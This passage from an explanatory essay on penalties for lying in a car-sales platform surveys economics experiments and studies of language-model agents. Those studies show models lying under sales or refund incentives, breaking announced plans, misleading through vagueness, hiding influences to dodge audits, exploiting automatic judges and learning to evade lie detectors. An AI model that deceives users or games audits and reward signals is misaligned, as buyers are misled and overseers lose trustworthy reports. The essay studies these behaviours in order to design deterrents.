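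In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the dealer loses some of its reputation by lying and later rebuilds it by telling the truth. A designer who treats lost reputation as permanent will therefore overestimate the deterrent. Pei's buyers also learn the truth about every past car. If they recognized a lie with a probability of only 0.2, most lies would leave the dealer's reputation intact.

Lying may even improve a person's reputation if people learn about one another mainly through gossip. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, had three agents exchange statements about how honest each of them was. Ten percent of lies were recognizable as lies. Over 100 runs, the least honest agent's reputation averaged about 0.2 when it followed the ordinary strategy of lying only sometimes, and 0.4 when it lied every time, partly because it then never made a damaging admission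 about itself. The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time, but its reputation averaged only about 0.65 because its honest opinions often contradicted what the others believed.

Enßlin and colleagues chose the agents' rules for illustration, so these numbers can't be used as estimates for a real market. But they suggest that a platform should base reputations on inspections rather than on what traders say about one another.

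### Comparing lies with bullshit

If 30% of cars with no known history have crashed, each bullshit denial causes an expected harm of 600, compared with 2,000 for a lie. One hundred bullshit denials therefore do as much harm, on average, as 30 lies. Bullshit can do more total harm than lying if many more sellers are ignorant than dishonest.

Bullshit can also change what informed speakers say. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) study a seller who knows a car's condition, rated from 0 to 1, and a buyer who wants to make an offer equal to it. The seller wants the offer to exceed the condition by b. Messages are free and nobody can check them. The seller says only whether the condition is "high" or "low", with the dividing point at 0.5 − 2b. At b = 0.2 that point is 0.1, so "high" covers nine cars in ten and the buyer learns very little from hearing it.

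Suppose there is a 10% chance that the speaker knows nothing about the car and wants only to push the offer in one direction. We can measure the buyer's error as the average squared difference between the offer and the car's real condition.

| Who might be speaking | Dividing point | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the informed seller | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 10% chance of an ignorant speaker who wants a high offer | 0.09 | 0.064 |
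| 10% chance of an ignorant speaker who wants a low offer | 0.23 | 0.054 |

In the second row, the ignorant speaker always says "high", which makes the message less useful. In the third row, the ignorant speaker always says "low". Buyers know that "low" may mean nothing, so they reduce their offers less when they hear it. Informed sellers of poor cars are then more willing to say "low", and buyers gain more from this honesty than they lose to the bullshit. But with a smaller conflict of interest, b = 0.1, the same 10% chance raises the error from 0.031 to 0.038.

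The result only partly challenges Harry Frankfurt's view that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. Srivastava and colleagues call the informed speaker a liar, although it withholds detail and never says anything false. An ignorant seller agent that praises every car also belongs in the second row, where bullshit makes the buyer worse off.

### What to do when the estimates stay wide

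If the harm is hard to estimate after the event, the buyer and seller can agree beforehand on a sum, known in contract law as liquidated damages. US courts generally enforce liquidated damages if the amount is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. English courts now ask whether the amount is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

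The seller could agree, for example, to pay 2,000 if the denial turns out to be false. Nobody would then have to work out what the buyer would have done without the lie. That sum covers compensation, but deterrence at p = 0.2 needs a further 8,000. A court applying the US test might refuse to enforce a sum four times the buyer's loss. The English test is more permissive here, because a platform has an interest in buyers being able to trust its listings.

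A buyer also has reason to be suspicious of a seller who refuses to sign. With p = 0.2 and a false-accusation rate of q = 0.05, promising to pay 8,000 costs a liar 1,600 on average but an honest seller only 400.

For deterrence, the designer can use upper and lower limits instead of exact figures. Suppose the gain G is at most 2,200, p is at least 0.25 and q is at most 0.04. In the worst case, the penalty must be at least 0.75 × 2,200/(0.25 − 0.04), or about 7,860. An honest seller whose sale is worth 500 will accept a penalty of up to 500/0.04 = 12,500. Any penalty between these two figures works for all values within the limits. If p could be as low as 0.16, however, the minimum rises to 15,400, and no penalty is sure to both deter lies and be acceptable to the honest seller. The designer should then improve inspections or measure p more accurately before setting a penalty.

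A platform can also start with a moderate penalty and adjust it. It should judge the effect by auditing a random sample of sales, because a fall in complaints may only mean that buyers are missing more lies. Detecting a small change takes a large sample. If 5% of denials are false, an audit of 200 denials will find 10 false ones on average, but 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the platform would need to audit about 900 denials before the change and 900 after it.

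Lying may also fall suddenly as the penalty rises. If every seller gains 2,000 from the lie and faces the same p of 0.2, raising the penalty from 5,000 to 7,000 doesn't reduce lying, because the lie still earns 200 on average. Lying stops only when the penalty passes 8,000. A platform that saw no effect at 7,000 might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work. If sellers gain different amounts, lying will decline more gradually, and each adjustment to the penalty will be more informative.

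Large dealers may tell the truth while the platform is measuring, so that it lowers the penalty, and then lie. The platform can make this harder by auditing at random times and basing each adjustment on many sellers. It should also publish each new penalty before it takes effect and apply it only to later statements, so that sellers know what penalty they could face when they decide whether to lie.

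## Whether people and language models respond to penalties as the theory assumes

A penalty of 8,000 deters the seller from lying only if whoever decides what the seller says weighs the gain from the lie against the expected penalty. Many people don't, because they dislike lying and tell the truth even when nobody could catch them. Language models vary too, and their response also depends on whether the penalty is part of their training, stated in their instructions or charged to the company that runs them.

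### People who tell the truth when nobody can check

In a standard experiment, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result. Suppose a six earns $50 and any other number earns nothing. The experimenter can't tell who lied, but knows that about 100 of 600 participants should roll a six. If 225 report a six, then about 125 of the 500 who rolled something else, or one in four, lied.

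The recognition probability p is zero in this experiment, so the deterrence condition predicts that all 500 will lie. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 papers on such experiments, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

A false report of a die roll costs only the experimenter money, while a lie in a sender-receiver game can cost another player money. The sender knows which of two choices is better for the receiver, but earns more if the receiver makes the other one, and sends a message that the receiver can't check. Many senders tell the truth in these games too.

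We can add this reluctance to the deterrence condition as an inner cost c, the sum of money that would just persuade someone to tell the lie if there were no penalty. If a liar who is caught returns the gain, truth is at least as good when

c + pF ≥ (1 − p)G.

With G at 2,000 and p at 0.2, a penalty of 5,000 rather than 8,000 is enough to deter an owner whose inner cost is 600, and an owner whose inner cost is 1,600 needs no penalty. An honest seller never bears the inner cost but sometimes has to pay a penalty. But a strategy-proof mechanism has to deter even the least reluctant owner, and deterring someone who doesn't mind lying at all still takes a penalty of 8,000. Lying aversion therefore reduces the number of lies at a given penalty more reliably than it reduces the penalty a designer needs.

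An inner cost may also make lies smaller without stopping them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender whose cost grows with the distance between the claim and the truth. Suppose a car's condition runs from 0 to 1, the buyer's offer equals the condition it infers, and the seller wants an offer 0.1 above the true condition. The seller loses the square of the gap between the offer and this target, plus the square of the exaggeration. In equilibrium, the seller of a car in condition 0.5 claims almost 0.6. Buyers expect this exaggeration and correctly infer 0.5, so a seller who truthfully claimed 0.5 would get an offer for a worse car. Claims can't exceed 1, so sellers of cars above about 0.86 all claim 1, and buyers can't tell these cars apart.

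Doubling the weight on the cost of lying halves the usual exaggeration to 0.05 but doesn't remove it. When the cost grows with the square of the distance from the truth, a very small lie costs almost nothing, while even a slightly better offer is worth something. A platform would create the same problem if its penalties for small lies were negligible. Penalties proportional to the gain from each lie avoid it.

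### Making people state the lie in words

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested whether a designer can deliberately use people's aversion to lying. Their experiment also shows that strategy-proofness doesn't stop agents from lying when they would do equally well by telling the truth.

In each round, two workers privately learned whether they were experts or beginners, then reported one or the other at the same time. Their reports determined their tasks and salaries. An expert always earned more by reporting truthfully. A beginner earned the same either way, but claiming to be an expert raised the other worker's pay by $2 and cost a third participant, the "staffer", $2. When both workers were beginners, each earned $2 and the staffer $5 if both were honest, compared with $4 each and $1 for the staffer if both lied.

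A rule based only on the workers' reports can't exclude this second outcome. Suppose a different mechanism gives the staffer the right result in equilibrium, whatever the workers believe about each other. Beginners can still behave as experts would under that mechanism. If this pretence was an equilibrium under direct reporting, it is also one under the new mechanism.

Brown and colleagues therefore changed the wording. In the explicit versions, workers had to type a full sentence such as "I am an expert". In the neutral versions, they typed "Option A" or "Option B", with the same consequences. Two further versions added a third option, "I decline to state" or "Option C". Lying then cost a beginner $2 if the other worker chose the third option, so it was no longer a dominant strategy.

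The experiment had 159 participants in 14 sessions at a Texas university, and each session had ten rounds that counted. The table shows what beginners did. In the neutral versions, "truth" means the option with the same consequences as an honest report.

| Version | Truth | Lie | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20% | 80% | – |
| Explicit sentences | 65% | 35% | – |
| Neutral labels with a third option | 27% | 68% | 5% |
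| Explicit sentences with a third option | 51% | 40% | 9% |

Explicit sentences alone cut lying by 45 percentage points. The third option alone cut it by 12 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Under neutral labels, 16 of 24 workers acted as experts in all ten rounds, but only four did when they had to type the sentence. The explicit wording raised the staffer's average pay from $3.27 to $4.17 and lowered the two workers' combined pay from $7.52 to $6.51.

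Brown and colleagues conclude that lying aversion deterred dishonesty more than weak dominance did, and the difference was statistically significant in all their comparisons. However, the third option was a very weak deterrent because workers chose it so rarely that a beginner's lie cost only 5 to 9 cents on average. The experiment therefore didn't compare the effect of wording with that of a penalty large enough to notice.

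Beginners also gained nothing directly from their own lies. Their lies helped the other worker, and they could only hope that others would do the same for them. A car owner who lies keeps the extra 2,000, so the same wording may deter fewer lies. It is still very easy to try, since a platform can ask owners to type "this car has never been in an accident" instead of letting them leave a box blank or accept a default.

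### Evasion in place of lies

People who dislike lying may still be willing to mislead. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) separate four things people can dislike about deceiving someone: trying to create a false belief, saying something false, leading the other person into a bad decision, and looking dishonest. A direct lie involves all four. A partial truth avoids saying something false, and may avoid looking dishonest if nobody can prove what the speaker knew.

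Three experiments with 3,615 participants tested this. A sender learned that the state was "Blue" but earned more if the receiver chose "Red". Each sender could either tell the truth or use the one form of deception available to them: a direct lie, pretending not to know, a partial truth or silence. Since some senders really were uninformed, a receiver couldn't be sure that a vague message was an evasion.

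Senders deceived less often when the only way to do so was a direct lie, and the differences from partial truth and from silence were statistically significant. In a second experiment, senders knew that the receiver would later learn what they had done. The gap between lies and evasions shrank, but senders still chose partial truths more often than lies, even though they expected lies to work better. Receivers did find lies the most convincing, followed by partial truths.

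The experiments show that people are less reluctant to deceive when they don't have to make a false statement. A penalty that applies only to lies adds a financial reason to evade instead of lying. The experiments don't directly show people replacing a lie with an evasion, because each sender had only one way to deceive.

Suppose the seller agent could instead say just that the service record lists no crash repair, and that this half-truth would add only 1,200 to the price on average because some buyers would ask further questions. If a seller caught lying only has to return the gain, the flat denial earns more, at 1,600 on average. A further penalty of 8,000 for lies reduces the denial's average profit to zero, so the seller switches to the half-truth, and the profit from dishonesty falls by only a quarter.

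One remedy, suggested by Alempaki and colleagues' second experiment, is to tell buyers after the sale what the seller knew. Another is to ask the seller whether the car has ever been in an accident and require a yes or no answer. The seller then has to admit the collision, refuse to answer, or tell an explicit lie, which people are more reluctant to tell.

### How often language models lie to reach a goal

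*AI-LieDar*, an early study by Su and colleagues (2024), tested six models in 2,160 conversations where their instructions conflicted with the truth, such as an instruction to sell a product with a known flaw. Every model was truthful less than half the time, and instructions to be truthful didn't eliminate lying. All six models are now old.

A false statement from a model may be an honest mistake, so later work first checks what the model knows. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) puts 18 models in the role of customer-service agents. Each model first judges, without any customer or business incentive, whether the records entitle a customer to a refund or other remedy. If it answers correctly, the test adds an incentive to deny the claim and counts the model's false statements. Under the incentive alone, some models rarely made false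 statements, while others made them in several of the eight service areas. Direct orders to lie raised the rate substantially for most models.

The task can matter as much as the model. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. The table gives a low and a high rate of broken announcements for each model, in groups where all five agents used it.

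| Model | Game with a low rate | Game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link: the lowest effort determines everyone's reward (15.3%) | Diner's Dilemma: the group splits the bill, so expensive orders pay (96.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link (0.0%) | Volunteer's Dilemma: one agent must pay a cost or all lose (61.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing ruins the lake (10.2%) | El Farol: the bar is fun only if under half attend (98.6%) |

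An agent that announces one thing and does another may have lied or changed its mind, and its private plan helps to show which. In the games with the highest rates, the plans already described more than 90% of the later breaches, but GPT-5.2's plans described only 4.5% of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The plans are text that the model generates, and they may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

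Frequent lying need not cause much harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced expensive orders, then almost always chose cheap ones, and each earned 2.99 per round on average. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but chose expensive orders, and each earned 2.00. A platform that fined every broken announcement would have charged both groups about the same.

Some models became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. A designer who measured only the first round would have greatly overestimated how much lying there was to deter. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work.

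Models may also mislead without saying anything false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure and eliminate the other players. Vague or noncommittal language made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, and outright falsehoods only 2.2%. Vagueness increased as players voted more of each other out, but it didn't reliably help impostors win.

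A fine for false statements would miss almost all of this deception. But Milkowski and Weninger tested only Llama 3.2, a fairly weak model, and 98% of what its agents said was suggestions or requests, such as a proposal to check a room. Unlike a denial of a collision, these can't be true or false. A sales dialogue requires more factual claims, so the share of lies would probably be higher.

### Penalties and instructions in the prompt

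A few words can change how much models lie, much as they did for the workers Brown and colleagues studied. In one test in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), a reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in 8 of 18 models. In the sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of agents' declared intentions were dishonest when the rules did not permit lying, and 65% were dishonest when they did. Agents bidding for contracts in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. Explicit permission led them to use more deception but didn't help them win.

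*DecepEval* (2026) tests nine leading models on neutral and altered versions of 1,532 workplace tasks. Adding pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict increased deception, even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

No published experiment appears to have varied the size of a stated fine for lying and counted how many lies a language model told. The closest evidence comes from studies that vary other parts of enforcement.

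*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varied who could see a punishment. Five agents repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and could promise an amount beforehand. A manager could then deduct tokens from any of them. Under public punishment, everyone saw whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. Under anonymous punishment, an agent saw only that it had lost tokens. The next table shows the percentage of promises that didn't match what the agent gave.

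| Model | Public punishment | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4 | 21.7 |

Four models broke more promises when punishment was anonymous, but the differences are small and each figure comes from only five runs of the game. The pattern would make sense if agents learn from a penalty only when the reason for it is clear. Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises whether or not punishment was anonymous.

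Seyedin and colleagues also argue that enforcement made uncooperative models cooperate, but communication between the models accounts for most of the improvement, and the threat of punishment may have added little. Grok contributed in 16% of rounds when it had no manager and couldn't communicate, and in every round when it had a manager and could communicate. In a separate experiment, it contributed in 95% of rounds with communication alone. Qwen contributed in 62% of rounds with communication alone and in between 56% and 76% with a manager.

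Models can follow a penalty closely when the instructions state the score each choice will receive. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models' reports of how much each part of a question influenced their answers. An auditor checks some parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes, then deducts points for errors in the report.

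If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid checks by rating nothing as important. Suppose altering one part changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three alterations. An honest report of 0.5 still loses about 0.08 points on average when checked, because three alterations give an imprecise estimate. A report of zero avoids the check and loses nothing. If the auditor instead chooses parts at random, a report of zero loses about 0.33 points on average when that part is checked, so honesty is better.

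Five commercial models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully when the audit rule changed and the payoffs were explicit. A car platform therefore shouldn't inspect only the cars whose sellers make detailed claims, since sellers could then avoid inspection by saying little. Zhang and colleagues show that it is enough to reserve a small part of the audit budget for checks that don't depend on the report.

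Designers should be more cautious about using models to predict how people will react to a fine. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens committed fewer crimes when punishment appeared more severe. This shows that a model associates severe punishment with less crime, which is also what most people would guess. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a punishment stage that increases cooperation among people did not increase it among model agents, because many of them punished the wrong players. A platform that lets agents penalise one another could therefore have a high rate of false accusations.

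### Penalties in training

A penalty can be stated in a model's prompt or applied during training. In training, it is a low score that changes the model's weights to make the penalised behaviour less likely. This does not require the model to have information about the penalty or a goal of avoiding it. Deterrence theory may still describe the result, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores best on average.

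Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested one prediction of the theory directly. If only the expected fine matters, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should work as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5. They trained a small language model to earn high scores from an automatic judge that it could learn to exploit. They checked a random share of its answers with better judges and fined the model when the original score was much higher than theirs.

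Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The trained model's answers beat the untrained model's in 66.6% of comparisons when training used no checks, 67.2% with rare large fines, and 71.4% with frequent small ones. Part of the reason may be that a rare, large fine dominates a training step, so the model learns mostly from a few extreme cases. Polinsky and Shavell's cheapest policy, the highest possible fine with few checks, is therefore a poor guide to training.

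Misconduct in this experiment meant exploiting the judge, which can include padding and formatting as well as inventing facts. A separate test measured false statements by asking Wang and colleagues' models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained with one automatic judge, which rewarded confident detail, invented facts in at least 97% of cases. Another judge rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining where to look something up. The two models trained with that judge invented facts in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The models thus evaded questions instead of inventing answers when evasion earned more reward. They had only one to two billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the exact rates may not carry over.

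The chance of detection, p, can also change during training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or better at avoiding detection, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches. p may therefore be lower at the end of training than when the designer measured it to calculate the penalty.

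Raising the penalty may not help if the inspector also responds to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver" that may give a bad answer and an "auditor" that decides whether to check it. Suppose an inspector on the car platform earns 400 for each lie found, pays 40 for each inspection and loses nothing for a false alarm. The inspector breaks even when one seller in ten lies. If fewer lie, inspectors stop checking and sellers go back to lying, so in equilibrium one seller in ten lies.

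If the platform doubles what a seller loses by being caught, inspectors in the new equilibrium check half as often, which is just enough to keep sellers indifferent between lying and honesty. One seller in ten still lies. To reduce lying, the platform has to pay inspectors more per lie found or make inspections cheaper. If it halves the cost of an inspection to 20, the share of sellers who lie also halves, to one in 20.

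Such an equilibrium may not be stable because both sides keep adjusting, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards repeatedly as the two models learn. In a test where one model wrote code and another checked it, this reduced confident but wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried.

### Who bears a software agent's penalty

When the platform fines a seller agent, the car's owner or the company that operates the agent pays. The model that wrote the false denial loses nothing and will write the same denial again unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions, so the fine works only if it leads someone to make such a change.

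That person might be the owner, the operator or the developer who trained the model. Each controls something different:

| Who pays | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Owner | Which agent to use, and which documents it can read |
| Operator | Instructions, goals, records of what the agent read, and checks before it sends a message |
| Developer | Training, and tests for dishonesty before release |

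The owner usually receives most of the gain, so the deterrence condition applies most directly to the owner. But an owner who sells one car every few years has no practical way to test an agent, and may not know that it lies. Penalizing such an owner punishes them for a choice they didn't make.

An operator with many customers can see how often its agent is caught lying. Suppose the agent tells the flat denial in 1,000 sales. At p = 0.2, the expected number of findings of lying is about 200, with a 95% chance that the actual number is within about 25 of that. A single owner faces an unpredictable loss of 8,000, but the operator faces a nearly certain total of about 1.6 million, which matches what sellers keep from the other 800 lies. If the owners keep that gain and the operator pays the fines, the operator has a strong reason to make the agent honest or to stop serving owners who want it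 to lie.

Operators should also be liable for lies they did not order. In the customer-service test described above, some models lied when they knew only that denying a claim would benefit the company. A rule that penalised operators only for explicitly telling a model to lie would give them a reason to set ambitious sales targets and let the model lie to meet them.

A developer is better placed to correct a fault that appears in every operator's agent. The platform may not deal directly with the developer, but an operator can require the developer by contract to compensate it if the model lies despite instructions to be honest. The operator would then need records to show whether the lie came from the model or from the operator's instructions.

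Fines can affect the model itself if someone trains it on the platform's findings. The developer should then also include honest denials that the platform wrongly judged to be lies, labelled as honest. Otherwise training would penalise truthful statements that look suspicious, and the model might learn to avoid clear answers about accidents.
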